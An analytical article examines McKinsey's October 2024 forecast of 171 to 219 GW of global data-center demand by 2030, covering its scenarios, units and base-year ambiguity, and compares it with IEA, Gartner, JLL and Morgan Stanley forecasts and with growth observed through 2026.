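# McKinsey's October 2024 forecast of 171–219 GW of global data-center demand by 2030

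## What McKinsey forecast and how the figure is built

Data centers house servers, storage devices and network equipment, along with the machinery that powers and cools them. They run websites, e-mail and company software, and increasingly they train and run artificial intelligence, including generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. On October 29, 2024, the consulting firm McKinsey & Company published *AI power*. *AI power* estimated current world demand for data-center capacity at 60 gigawatts and projected a rise to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, mostly because of AI.

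Bhargs Srivathsan, Marc Sorel and Pankaj Sachdeva, partners in McKinsey's American offices, led the work. McKinsey also credits their colleagues Arjita Bhan, Haripreet Batra, Raman Sharma, Rishi Gupta and Surbhi Choudhary. They wrote for investors in the data-center business and for its owners and operators, construction firms, equipment makers and energy suppliers. Most of the text covers cooling systems, electrical design and business opportunities in a build-out that McKinsey expected to cost more than a trillion dollars. The forecast takes up a few paragraphs and charts, and one sentence explains its method.

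### Units

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which electricity flows, and equals 1,000 megawatts (MW). The industry uses it to describe a data center's size, meaning the most power the site can draw. McKinsey notes that a 30 MW data center was considered large a decade earlier and that 200 MW had become normal. At 200 MW each, it would take roughly 1,100 data centers to reach 219 GW.

A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures electricity used over time. Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Data centers usually draw less than their maximum, and their average draw as a share of that maximum is called the load factor. A 1 GW site with a load factor of 70 percent uses about 6.1 TWh a year.

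A data center's capacity in gigawatts can also refer to either IT load or facility power. IT load is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power also includes cooling, electrical losses and everything else in the building. Electricity from the grid reaches a server through transformers, switchgear, a battery system that bridges the seconds before backup generators start, and distribution units (Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond compute*), and some of it turns into heat on the way. Engineers compare the two measures using power usage effectiveness, the whole site's electricity use divided by that of the IT equipment. In August 2025, McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* gave current industry averages of 1.5 to 1.7 and a target for modern sites as low as 1.1. At 1.5, a gigawatt of IT load needs 1.5 GW of supply.

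McKinsey projected demand for data-center capacity, which is the amount customers would want whether or not anyone builds it. The 219 GW figure is therefore not a prediction of how much capacity will exist in 2030, and McKinsey warned that supply could fall short.

### The three scenarios

McKinsey gave three possible outcomes for 2030, each with a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage increase that would turn the starting figure into the final one. The last two columns below are calculated from McKinsey's numbers.

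| Scenario | Demand in 2030 | Growth a year, 2023–2030 | Implied demand in 2023 | Multiple of the "current" 60 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 171 GW | 19% | 51 GW | 2.9 |
| Middle | 219 GW | 22% | 54 GW | 3.7 |
| High | 298 GW | 27% | 56 GW | 5.0 |

The first two make up the range people usually quote. McKinsey tied that range to "current trends" and called the 298 GW outcome "less likely yet still possible". It assigned no probabilities.

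The quoted range therefore runs from McKinsey's low scenario to its middle one, which makes 219 GW the central case. A reader who sees only "171 to 219 GW" will naturally take it for the full range, with a best guess around 195. McKinsey's *Data center demands*, a chart from April 2025, labels 219 GW "continued momentum" and attributes about 70 percent of it to AI, the same share that the October report gives for its "midrange scenario". Retellings have tended to omit the high scenario. McKinsey's *Powering the future* later repeated only 171 to 219, although OCOLO's *New Research from McKinsey*, an industry blog post published the same day as the October report, gave the range as 171 to 298.

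McKinsey's phrase "annual demand" for the 2030 figures can also cause confusion. The forecast of 171 to 219 GW is the total level of demand in 2030, not the amount added each year.

Small differences in annual growth have a large effect over seven years. In the middle scenario, one extra percentage point a year adds about 13 GW by 2030, more than a fifth of McKinsey's figure for current global demand.

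### Which year the 60 GW describes

The growth rates run from 2023, so each scenario implies a level of demand in that year. Seven years of 22 percent growth multiply demand by 4.02, so reaching 219 GW requires a start of about 54 GW. The low scenario implies about 51 GW and the high one about 56 GW, all below 60 GW. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even if each published rate were off by half a percentage point in either direction, the starting figures would lie between about 49 and 57.5 GW. Starting from 60 GW, demand would have to grow by 16, 20 and 26 percent a year to reach the three end points.

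"Current" most likely means 2024, since one year of 19 percent growth takes 51 GW to about 60. This reading also fits McKinsey's statement elsewhere in the report that, to avoid a shortage, the industry would have to build at least twice the capacity it had built since 2000 in under a quarter of the time. The years left until the end of 2030 are about a quarter of the years since 2000 if counted from late 2024, but closer to a third if counted from 2023.

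This is an inference, and some evidence doesn't fit it. In the middle scenario, a year of growth from 54 GW gives 66 GW, well above 60. McKinsey also used "today" loosely that month. Its *The role of power in unlocking the European AI revolution*, which appeared five days before the global report and shares two authors with it, gives 10 GW of European demand once as today's figure and once as the figure for 2023. The three implied starting points also differ, even though 2023 was already over. Even allowing for rounding, the low one is slightly below the other two, and McKinsey does not explain why.

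The required growth rate depends on the base year. Demand would have to grow 24 percent a year to rise from 60 GW in 2024 to 219 GW in 2030, two percentage points more than the published rate.

### How much of the demand is AI

McKinsey uses "AI-ready capacity" to mean data centers with the power density and cooling that advanced AI hardware needs. Power density is how much electricity one rack of servers draws. According to McKinsey, the average had risen from 8 to 17 kilowatts per rack in two years and could reach 30 by 2027. Training a model such as those behind ChatGPT can take over 80 kilowatts per rack, and racks built around Nvidia's GB200 chip can draw up to 120. Air cooling is generally adequate only up to about 50 kilowatts per rack, so many older buildings cannot take this equipment without a refit.

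In the middle scenario, demand for AI-ready capacity grows 33 percent a year from 2023 and reaches about 153 GW in 2030, around 70 percent of all demand. Generative AI accounts for about 88 GW, or around 40 percent of all demand. The remaining 65 GW or so is for other kinds of advanced AI, which McKinsey does not list.

Growth of 33 percent a year for seven years multiplies a quantity by 7.36, so 153 GW in 2030 implies about 21 GW in 2023. That is 38 percent of the scenario's starting demand, a large share for the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The share is more plausible given that the figure counts capacity that can host AI, some of which may be used for other work.

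Subtracting AI-ready demand from the total leaves demand for ordinary data centers, which grows from about 34 GW to 66 GW, or 10 percent a year. AI-ready demand accounts for roughly four fifths of the total increase. If it stayed at 21 GW, the middle scenario would end near 87 GW instead of 219 GW, still well above the present level.

McKinsey estimated that by 2030 hyperscalers would host 60 to 65 percent of AI workloads in Europe and the United States. Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers for themselves and for cloud customers. They already owned more than half of the world's AI-ready capacity. McKinsey reasoned that most businesses use ready-made models that run in a public cloud, but added that more of them may come to train models on their own data and want private hosting. The percentage covers workloads in two regions, so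 multiplying it by the worldwide 153 GW would not give the hyperscalers' share of capacity. A workload hosted by a hyperscaler may also run in a building the company doesn't own, since hyperscalers rent space from colocation providers, which build data centers and lease them to others.

### What McKinsey disclosed about the method

McKinsey names the things that make future demand hard to pin down, and offers them as the reason for giving a range:

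- how quickly organizations adopt advanced AI;
- which mix of chips they install, and how much power those chips draw;
- how AI work divides between cloud data centers and edge computing, which means processing on devices or at small sites near the user;
- how much computing, storage and networking a typical AI workload needs.

McKinsey does not publish the steps of its calculation, but one can guess at them from this list. An analyst would estimate the amount of AI work, subtract the part that runs at the edge, convert the remainder into chips, multiply by the power each chip draws, and add the power for storage and networking. Ordinary computing would need a separate estimate.

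In the April 2025 chart, McKinsey names its Data Center Demand Model as the source and lists reports from Gartner and IDC, two market-research firms, and from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. If the October 2024 forecast drew on the same material, its view of chip demand came partly from Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in high forecasts.

McKinsey's model is proprietary, and outsiders can check little in the published numbers beyond the compound growth arithmetic. McKinsey does not give the adoption curve behind any scenario, the number of chips, the power it assigns to each, or how quickly it expects them to become more efficient. The efficiency assumption could change the result substantially. A chip that does twice the work per watt halves the power needed for a fixed amount of work, but cheaper computing may also lead people to use more of it, so a forecaster has to estimate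 both effects. McKinsey also does not show which assumptions separate 171 GW from 298 GW. Readers who disagree with its assumed pace of adoption, for example, cannot substitute their own figure and recalculate the forecast.

### IT load or facility power

In the body of the October 2024 report, McKinsey does not specify whether its gigawatts measure IT load or total power demand. Its other work suggests IT load. In its article on Europe, McKinsey forecasts that "total IT load demand" there will grow from 10 GW in 2023 to about 35 GW in 2030. The UK government also presents McKinsey's projection for British AI demand as IT load in an evidence annex on computing. McKinsey's *Powering AI*, from July 2026, distinguishes the two measures, equating about 84 GW of new American IT load with about 120 GW of new total power demand.

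That last pair gives a ratio of 1.43. If that ratio held worldwide, and if the October figures are IT load, 171 to 219 GW of capacity demand would mean 244 to 313 GW of facility power, and the high scenario would mean about 426 GW. A power company that took 219 GW as the grid load would then underestimate it by about 94 GW.

McKinsey's electricity figures allow a partial cross-check, because gigawatts and terawatt-hours together imply a load factor. For the world in 2030, McKinsey gave about 220 GW and 1,400 TWh. For the United States, McKinsey's *How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI's hunger* gave 25 GW in 2024 and more than 80 GW in 2030, and its *AI's power binge* gave consumption of 178 TWh in 2024 and 606 TWh in 2030. The European article gave consumption rising from 62 TWh to more than 150 TWh. The table shows the load factor on each reading, using the ratio of 1.43 for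 the second.

| | GW | TWh | Load factor if GW are facility power | Load factor if GW are IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2030 | 220 | 1,400 | 73% | 51% |
| United States, 2024 | 25 | 178 | 81% | 57% |
| United States, 2030 | over 80 | 606 | up to 86% | up to 61% |
| Europe, 2023 | 10 | 62 | 71% | 50% |
| Europe, 2030 | 35 | over 150 | about 49% | about 34% |

These numbers are somewhat inconsistent with the IT-load reading, because McKinsey cites experts who put hyperscalers' average use of their capacity at 80 to 95 percent, and the facility-power column comes closer to that. Lower load factors are possible if customers reserve capacity they do not fill, or if equipment seldom runs at its rated maximum. Neither reading fits Europe well, since capacity there grows 3.5-fold while electricity use grows less than 2.5-fold. McKinsey's capacity and electricity figures therefore probably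 come from separate calculations.

IT load is still the better reading of the figure, since McKinsey used that term for the same kind of forecast in the same week. But this is an interpretation of the October report, so the conversion to facility power is uncertain too.

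## Higher and lower forecasts for 2030, and why they differ

Most forecasters publish either capacity in gigawatts or electricity use in terawatt-hours, but not both, so McKinsey's rank depends on the unit. Its middle scenario of 219 GW is in the middle of the published capacity forecasts, but its 1,400 TWh forecast for the same year is higher than the main electricity forecasts.

### Lower forecasts

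The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, estimated that data centers used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh in 2030, or growth of 15 percent a year. The key input is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, which the IEA weighs against limits on supply so that the forecast reflects what factories can deliver.

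The IEA ran three other cases. In Lift-Off, people adopt AI faster and builders meet fewer obstacles. Consumption triples to roughly 1,245 TWh by 2030 and passes 1,700 TWh in 2035. In High Efficiency, better chips, software and buildings do the same work with over 15 percent less electricity, and consumption reaches about 970 TWh in 2035. In Headwinds, adoption is slow, local bottlenecks limit growth, and consumption levels off at around 700 TWh. McKinsey's 1,400 TWh for 2030 is above the IEA's highest case for that year.

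A year later, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026) left the forecast almost unchanged, projecting that data-center electricity use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Spending on data centers had surged, but the IEA judged that shortages of chips and electrical equipment had made faster growth through 2030 less likely. It saw more potential for higher demand after 2030, once investment had eased those shortages.

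In November 2026 the IEA raised its 2030 figure slightly, to about 1,000 TWh, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) ties that number to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which covers policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026).

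The property-services firm JLL projects in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) that global data-center capacity will grow by 97 GW between 2025 and 2030 to reach 200 GW. That puts the 2025 level at 103 GW and growth at 14 percent a year. The total covers hyperscale and colocation sites as well as the data centers that companies run on their own premises. JLL expects supply to grow by 17 percent a year in the Americas, 12 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 10 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It names the power grid as the main constraint, with average waits of more than four years for a connection in the leading markets.

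### Higher forecasts

Gartner (2026), a market-research firm whose reports McKinsey lists among its sources, estimated in June that data centers worldwide demanded 104 GW of power in 2025 and would demand 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. It bases this forecast on the growth of AI servers, whose electricity use it expects to rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027. AI servers would then use more than conventional servers, which stay near 200 TWh. Cooling and other infrastructure would add 243 TWh in 2027. For all data centers, Gartner estimates 447 TWh in 2025 and forecasts more than 1,200 TWh in 2030.

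Morgan Stanley's forecast is higher still. The bank expects worldwide IT capacity to grow from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). Developers would have to add about 180 GW in four years, more than the total capacity expected at the end of 2026.

Recent spending and use give these forecasts some support. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to raise that by 75 percent in 2026. The major suppliers of AI models reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year. If this growth continued for even a few years, a forecast based on server shipments could be too low.

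The table sets the forecasts side by side. The McKinsey starting figure comes from running its 22 percent growth rate back from 219 GW.

| Forecast | Starting level | 2030 | Growth a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14% | Electricity used |
| Gartner, electricity | 447 TWh (2025) | over 1,200 TWh | 22% | Electricity used |
| JLL | 103 GW (2025) | 200 GW | 14% | Capacity supplied |
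| McKinsey, middle scenario | 81 GW (2025) | 219 GW | 22% | Capacity customers want |
| Gartner, power | 104 GW (2025) | 290 GW | 23% | Power demand |
| Morgan Stanley | 136 GW (end of 2026) | 316 GW | 23% | IT capacity |

### Growth rates and starting levels

The growth rates fall into two groups, 14 to 15 percent a year and 22 to 23 percent. Over five years, the lower rates roughly double the starting level, and the higher rates multiply it by 2.7 or 2.8. Goldman Sachs belongs with the lower group. ITPro's *Can data center supply keep up with AI demand?* reports that the bank expects data centers to use 175 percent more power in 2030 than in 2023, which is growth of 15 to 16 percent a year.

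These forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. JLL projects how much capacity developers will supply, and the IEA includes supply limits in its base case, while McKinsey projected how much capacity customers would want. If supply falls short of demand, as McKinsey warned it might, forecasts of 200 GW of supply and 219 GW of demand could both be right. That doesn't explain why Morgan Stanley expects more capacity to exist in 2030 than McKinsey thought customers would want, but Morgan Stanley also had two more years of evidence.

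The other part of the gap between the JLL and McKinsey forecasts comes from how much of today's capacity each firm counts as AI. JLL puts AI at about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025 and half in 2030. If those shares applied to capacity as well, AI would grow from 26 to 100 GW, or 31 percent a year, and everything else from 77 to 100 GW, or 5 percent a year. McKinsey's rate for AI-ready capacity is 33 percent, so the two firms nearly agree on how fast AI capacity will grow. But McKinsey's numbers imply that 45 percent of demand was already AI-ready in 2025. Applying those JLL growth rates to a 103 GW stock with that larger AI share gives a 2030 total of about 250 GW instead of 200. The comparison is rough, because AI-ready capacity can host other work and a workload is not a unit of power, but it suggests that a large part of the disagreement is about AI's share of capacity in 2025.

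Gartner and McKinsey differ in the opposite way, with almost the same growth rate but very different starting levels. Gartner's 2030 figure is 71 GW higher than McKinsey's middle scenario. If Gartner's initial 104 GW grew at McKinsey's 22 percent a year, it would still reach 281 GW by 2030, so the higher start explains about 62 GW of the gap and faster growth only about 9 GW. Morgan Stanley's forecast is also higher mainly because of its starting level, which is 136 GW for the end of 2026, compared with about 99 GW implied by McKinsey's forecast. At McKinsey's growth rate, that 136 GW would reach 301 GW by 2030.

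Gartner's starting level may be so much higher because McKinsey underestimated existing capacity, or because the two firms count different things. Gartner calls its gigawatts "data center power demand", and its electricity figures include cooling, so its gigawatts may well be facility power. McKinsey's are more likely IT load. In Gartner's table, total electricity use is about 1.5 times what servers use. Dividing by that ratio turns 104 GW into about 67 GW and 290 GW into about 190 GW, which would make McKinsey's 219 GW the higher forecast. Gartner doesn't define its gigawatts precisely enough to settle the matter. Morgan Stanley's figure is explicitly IT capacity, so its gap with McKinsey's remains if McKinsey's figure is also IT load.

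Gartner's forecast of data-center electricity use in 2030 is at least 200 TWh higher than the IEA's, even though its 2025 estimate is lower (447 TWh against 485 TWh). Gartner's faster projected growth accounts for the entire difference.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Comparing McKinsey's capacity forecast with the IEA's electricity forecast requires a load factor. McKinsey used one to convert other organizations' forecasts in *The Global Race to Power AI and Manufacturing is Accelerating in 2026* (2026), a set of slides on the American power market. A footnote gives the assumption as 6.29 TWh a year for each gigawatt, "based on 2024 ratios", which is a load factor of 72 percent.

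At that ratio, 171 GW would use about 1,080 TWh a year and 219 GW about 1,380 TWh, both above the IEA's 945 TWh. The IEA's figure would correspond to 150 GW, which is less than McKinsey's low scenario.

However, the ratio describes the United States in 2024, and other data imply much lower ratios. Gartner's figures of 447 TWh and 104 GW imply a load factor of 49 percent, and its 2030 figures imply about 47 percent. Dividing the IEA's electricity figures by JLL's capacity figures gives 54 percent in both 2025 and 2030, so the two forecasts are consistent with each other. The table applies each load factor to McKinsey's quoted range.

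| Source of the ratio | Load factor | 171 GW | 219 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, United States, 2024 | 72% | 1,080 TWh | 1,380 TWh |
| IEA electricity on JLL capacity, 2025 | 54% | 805 TWh | 1,030 TWh |
| Gartner, world, 2025 | 49% | 735 TWh | 940 TWh |

At Gartner's load factor, McKinsey's middle scenario of 219 GW would use almost exactly the IEA's 945 TWh. The low scenario of 171 GW would match that figure at a load factor of 63 percent. To match the IEA's newer figure of 1,000 TWh, the load factor would have to be 52 percent in the middle scenario and 67 percent in the low one.

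Load factors may be low during rapid construction. The IEA notes that operators fill data centers with servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. The faster the industry grows, the larger the share of its buildings that are new and partly empty. A ratio taken from 2024 could then overstate how much electricity each gigawatt will use in 2030.

A low load factor does not fully reconcile McKinsey with the IEA, because McKinsey's own electricity forecast of 1,400 TWh implies a load factor of 73 percent at 219 GW. With the same capacity and a load factor near 50 percent, data centers would use about a third less electricity than McKinsey forecasts.

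The 49 percent load factor that closes the gap is plausible if McKinsey counted facility power, but looks low if it counted IT load. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) models Europe's power system with hourly load profiles measured at British data centers and at very large sites in Texas. It gives their load factors as 67 and 52 percent, though one of its figure captions has 60 and 45. The paper multiplies IT capacity by the load profile and by power usage effectiveness, using the IEA's European projection of 1.29 for 2030. If McKinsey's gigawatts are IT load, the same formula turns 219 GW into about 1,290 TWh at the 52 percent load factor and 1,660 TWh at 67 percent, and 171 GW into at least 1,000 TWh.

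### Europe as a second check

Hemmati and colleagues collected three capacity forecasts for Europe, from McKinsey, the IEA, and ICIS, a firm that sells market data on energy and other commodities. McKinsey's and the IEA's forecasts can therefore be compared directly in gigawatts.

| Forecast for Europe | Capacity in 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 27 GW | 11% |
| ICIS | 30.4 GW | 15% |
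| McKinsey | 35 GW | 20% |

McKinsey's forecast is again the highest, 30 percent above the IEA's. Faster growth explains the whole gap, because McKinsey started from a lower base. Its 10 GW in 2023 would have become about 14 GW by 2025, whereas the IEA starts from a current level of 16 GW.

Load factor explains none of the gap between the two European forecasts. The IEA expects European data centers to use 115 TWh in 2030 and McKinsey expects more than 150 TWh, so McKinsey's electricity forecast is also about 30 percent higher. Each forecaster's capacity and electricity figures for Europe imply a load factor of about 49 percent, far below the 73 percent in McKinsey's world figures.

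ICIS forecasts less capacity than McKinsey but generally more electricity use, which Hemmati and colleagues attribute to a higher load factor.

### The case that the forecasts run high

One reason to doubt the higher forecasts is a shortage of chips. According to the IEA, high-end memory became scarce in late 2025, which began to limit how many AI servers the industry could make. The leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. High-end memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

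A chip shortage is relevant to McKinsey's demand forecast because it reduces demand for data centers, since customers who cannot get chips have little use for a building to put them in. In a power shortage, customers still want the capacity, but it cannot be powered.

The consulting firm Bain wrote in *AI Data Center Forecast* (June 2026) that constraints on AI processors and construction were easing and that power had become the bottleneck. Bain gives no figures for this, and the IEA's data on memory prices and stocks are stronger evidence about 2026 and 2027, though they are less useful for judging 2030. If the shortage ends in 2028, manufacturers would have two or three years to catch up, and the shortage might mainly delay growth.

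The second argument is efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy AI uses per task has been falling at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now. In describing its Headwinds case, the IEA also notes that better equipment offset most of the growth in use in the early 2010s. A forecast made then by simply extending the growth in computing would have greatly overestimated electricity use.

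The argument against expecting efficiency to cut demand is that people have moved on to heavier uses. Generating video, working through long chains of reasoning and carrying out multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. McKinsey cites the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper can increase its use so much that total consumption rises. Its slides also list software and hardware efficiency among the main drivers of its model. Savings of 15 percent, as in the IEA's High Efficiency case, would bring McKinsey's 1,400 TWh down to about 1,190 TWh, still well above the IEA's own forecast. To close the gap, efficiency would have to improve much faster than in that case, or adoption would have to slow as well.

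Money may be a tighter limit. The IEA estimates that its lower projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, and that an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. At those prices, $3.9 trillion would buy 78 to 98 GW, close to JLL's 97 GW of new supply. McKinsey's middle scenario implies about 138 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030, which would cost $5.5 trillion to $6.9 trillion if it were all advanced AI data centers. Ordinary data centers are cheaper, so the actual total would be lower. But technology companies already expected their 2026 spending to absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. Further growth on that scale depends on lenders and shareholders, who had become more cautious by early 2026.

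Goldman Sachs has modeled a milder scenario, in which AI demand drops by 20 percent between 2025 and 2030. ITPro reports that the share of data-center space in use would then be eight percentage points below the bank's base case, and owners might have to cut their rents.

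## How the forecast compares with events since 2024

The forecast is for 2030, four years from now, but each scenario also implies a level of demand for the years in between. Working back from 2030 at each scenario's growth rate gives this path.

| Scenario | Growth a year | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 72 GW | 85 GW | 171 GW |
| Middle | 22% | 81 GW | 99 GW | 219 GW |
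| High | 27% | 90 GW | 115 GW | 298 GW |

Steady growth is a simplification, but McKinsey's April 2025 chart has 82 GW for 2025, almost exactly on the middle path.

Gartner probably counts facility power and McKinsey IT load. Gartner's 132 GW for 2026 is above even the high scenario in this table, but multiplying the middle scenario's 99 GW by 1.43, the ratio between the two measures, gives about 142 GW. Growth rates are a fairer way to compare the firms' figures, because a constant ratio between two measures cancels out when one year is divided by the year before.

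### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while total electricity demand grew 3 percent. The 17 percent is below the 19 percent annual growth in McKinsey's low scenario, but some lag between capacity and electricity use is normal while new buildings fill up. Growth was also too slow to meet McKinsey's forecast for electricity use, 1,400 TWh in 2030. Reaching that level required growth of about 22 percent a year from the IEA's 2024 level, and now requires almost 24 percent.

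AI-focused data centers grew much faster, by 50 percent in 2025 according to the IEA's estimate (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). Using satellite tracking, the agency also found that the capacity of "AI factories", specialized sites for training and running advanced models, had more than tripled in 18 months (Eco-Business, *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*). McKinsey's chart shows AI capacity growing by 13 GW in 2025 to 44 GW, an increase of about 42 percent.

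These two IEA growth rates limit how large AI's share could have been in 2024. If electricity use grew 50 percent at AI-focused sites and 17 percent at all data centers, AI-focused sites used at most about a third of data-center electricity that year, unless use at other data centers fell over the same period. McKinsey's figures imply that AI made up almost half of capacity demand at that point. The IEA may define AI more narrowly, but its figures, like JLL's, suggest that McKinsey's forecast started with too high an AI share.

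American growth was closer to the forecast. 451 Research, a market-research business within S&P Global, estimates that grid power supplied to US data centers rose 25 percent in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That is close to McKinsey's September 2024 forecast that US data centers would use 26 percent more electricity in 2025. In June 2025, 451 Research had expected 58 GW, and in September it raised that to 61.8 GW (S&P Global, 2025), which was still too low.

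Only forecasts are available for 2026. Gartner expected in June that data centers' worldwide electricity use would rise 26 percent during the year to 565 TWh, and their power demand 27 percent. If that proves right, demand will have grown in 2026 at the pace of McKinsey's high scenario.

| What grew | Year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| World data-center electricity use (IEA) | 2025 | 17% |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centers (IEA) | 2025 | 50% |
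| US grid power for data centers (451 Research) | 2025 | 25% |
| World data-center electricity use (Gartner, forecast) | 2026 | 26% |
| World data-center power demand (Gartner, forecast) | 2026 | 27% |

Spending has grown faster than any of the totals. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) cites a Barclays estimate that Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would together invest roughly $390 billion in 2025, 71 percent more than the year before. McKinsey estimates hyperscalers' capital spending growth at about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026.

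Capital spending is a poor measure of capacity, because most of the money buys computers, whose price per gigawatt can change. McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, from April 2025, estimates that 125 GW of new AI capacity would cost $5.2 trillion, or about $42 billion per gigawatt, with 60 percent going to chips and other computing hardware. At that price, $390 billion buys a little over 9 GW, compared with the 13 GW of AI capacity that McKinsey expected the world to add in 2025. The $390 billion includes some spending on things other than AI data centers, but leaves out many other companies that were also building. The spending is therefore roughly what the middle scenario requires, but it isn't enough evidence to favor that scenario over the ones on either side.

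### Why McKinsey and 451 Research differ on the United States

McKinsey put US data-center demand in 2025 at 34 GW, about half of 451 Research's 64.4 GW. Both firms have good data on the country, and most of the gap comes from differences in what they count.

451 Research counts the grid power supplied to hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers, including power for cooling and lighting. It excludes enterprise data centers, which companies run for themselves. McKinsey's regional breakdown, which cites 451 Research among its sources, divides capacity only between hyperscalers and colocation providers. The regions total 34 GW, leaving no capacity for cryptocurrency mining.

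McKinsey's 34 GW also appears to be IT load. According to the same slides, about 65 GW of new data-center demand would need 90 to 100 GW of firm generating capacity (power plants that can run when needed). That ratio is roughly 1.4 to 1.5, again close to 1.43. Multiplying 34 GW by 1.43 gives about 49 GW, close to the research firm BloombergNEF's estimate, reported by Utility Dive, that installed American capacity topped 47 GW at the end of 2025.

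That leaves about 16 GW of the gap with 451 Research's figure. Crypto mining accounts for some of it, and the rest may reflect the difference between the power available to a site and the power it draws. If American data centers drew 64.4 GW all year, they would use 564 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate for all data centers worldwide. 451 Research's figure must therefore be closer to peak or contracted supply than to average use.

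### McKinsey's later global figures

*The cost of compute* kept 219 GW as the central figure and added three scenarios for AI. In the middle scenario, AI demand reaches 156 GW in 2030, including 125 GW added between 2025 and 2030 at a cost of $5.2 trillion. The constrained scenario adds 78 GW for $3.7 trillion, and the accelerated scenario adds 205 GW for $7.9 trillion. Ordinary computing costs another $1.5 trillion, which brings the middle scenario's total to $6.7 trillion.

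The October 2024 scenarios almost certainly share one forecast for non-AI demand and differ only in AI demand, although McKinsey had not said so. An increase of 125 GW brings AI demand to 156 GW, which implies a starting point of 31 GW. Adding that 31 GW and the April chart's 64 GW of non-AI demand in 2030 to each of the three increases gives totals of 173, 220 and 300 GW. Each total is within about 2 GW of an October scenario, too close a match to be a coincidence. If so, none of the scenarios allows for slower growth in conventional cloud services.

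McKinsey attributes its constrained case partly to supply-chain limits, so at least the low end of its "demand" forecast depends in part on what the industry can build.

In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost about 18 times less to train and 36 times less to run than GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model. McKinsey judged that more experimentation and training would probably offset the savings, and did not change its forecast. According to the IEA, AI-focused electricity use grew 50 percent in 2025, which supports McKinsey's judgment, at least in the short run.

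McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, published in December 2025, still forecast total demand of 219 GW in 2030. Demand for training, which builds AI models, would grow 22 percent a year, from 23 GW in 2025 to 62 GW in 2030. Demand for inference, which runs the finished models for users, would grow 35 percent a year, from 21 GW to 93 GW, overtaking training. Demand for all other computing would grow 11 percent a year to 64 GW.

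More than half of the expected increase in AI and non-AI demand together therefore depends on inference, the part McKinsey is least sure about. McKinsey warns in its December article that more efficient chips, smaller models and limits on new construction could slow growth to between 4 and 7 percent a year, but it does not calculate the effect on demand. If the warning applies to inference, as the context suggests, inference would need only 25 to 29 GW in 2030, and total demand would be 151 to 155 GW. That total is below the low scenario, while the article's headline forecast is still 219 GW.

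McKinsey's 2026 forecasts for the United States don't include a new global total. McKinsey's *Data centers*, an article on energy investment, repeats the prediction that global spending could reach $7 trillion by 2030, which is the rounded cost of meeting the earlier forecast. The global forecast now looks inconsistent with the American ones.

### McKinsey's American revisions

In September 2024, McKinsey expected U.S. data-center demand to grow from 25 GW in 2024 to more than 80 GW in 2030. The figure for 2030 in the December 2025 article was 90 GW or more. Early in 2026, the central figure was 96 GW, with a range of 81 to 114 GW, and by July the central figure had risen to 121 GW.

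McKinsey seems to have raised its forecast by about half in under two years. Only the July figure is labeled "IT demand", so part of the increase could come from a change of measure, but that is unlikely. The early 2026 slides repeat the first forecast's 25 GW for 2024, which suggests a single series, and their ratio of firm capacity to demand is consistent with IT load. Subtracting the 84 GW of new IT load from 121 GW leaves a starting level of 37 GW, slightly above the 34 GW in the slides, whereas a switch from facility power to IT load would have lowered it.

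The July figure of 121 GW is above the top of the range McKinsey had given only months before. In the early 2026 slides, growth of 27 percent a year appeared only in a scenario of accelerated AI demand, but by July it was the main forecast. McKinsey nonetheless called the path to 2030 "relatively certain in all scenarios", citing announced projects, secured grid connections and companies' published spending plans. The size of its revision is a reason to be skeptical of that claim.

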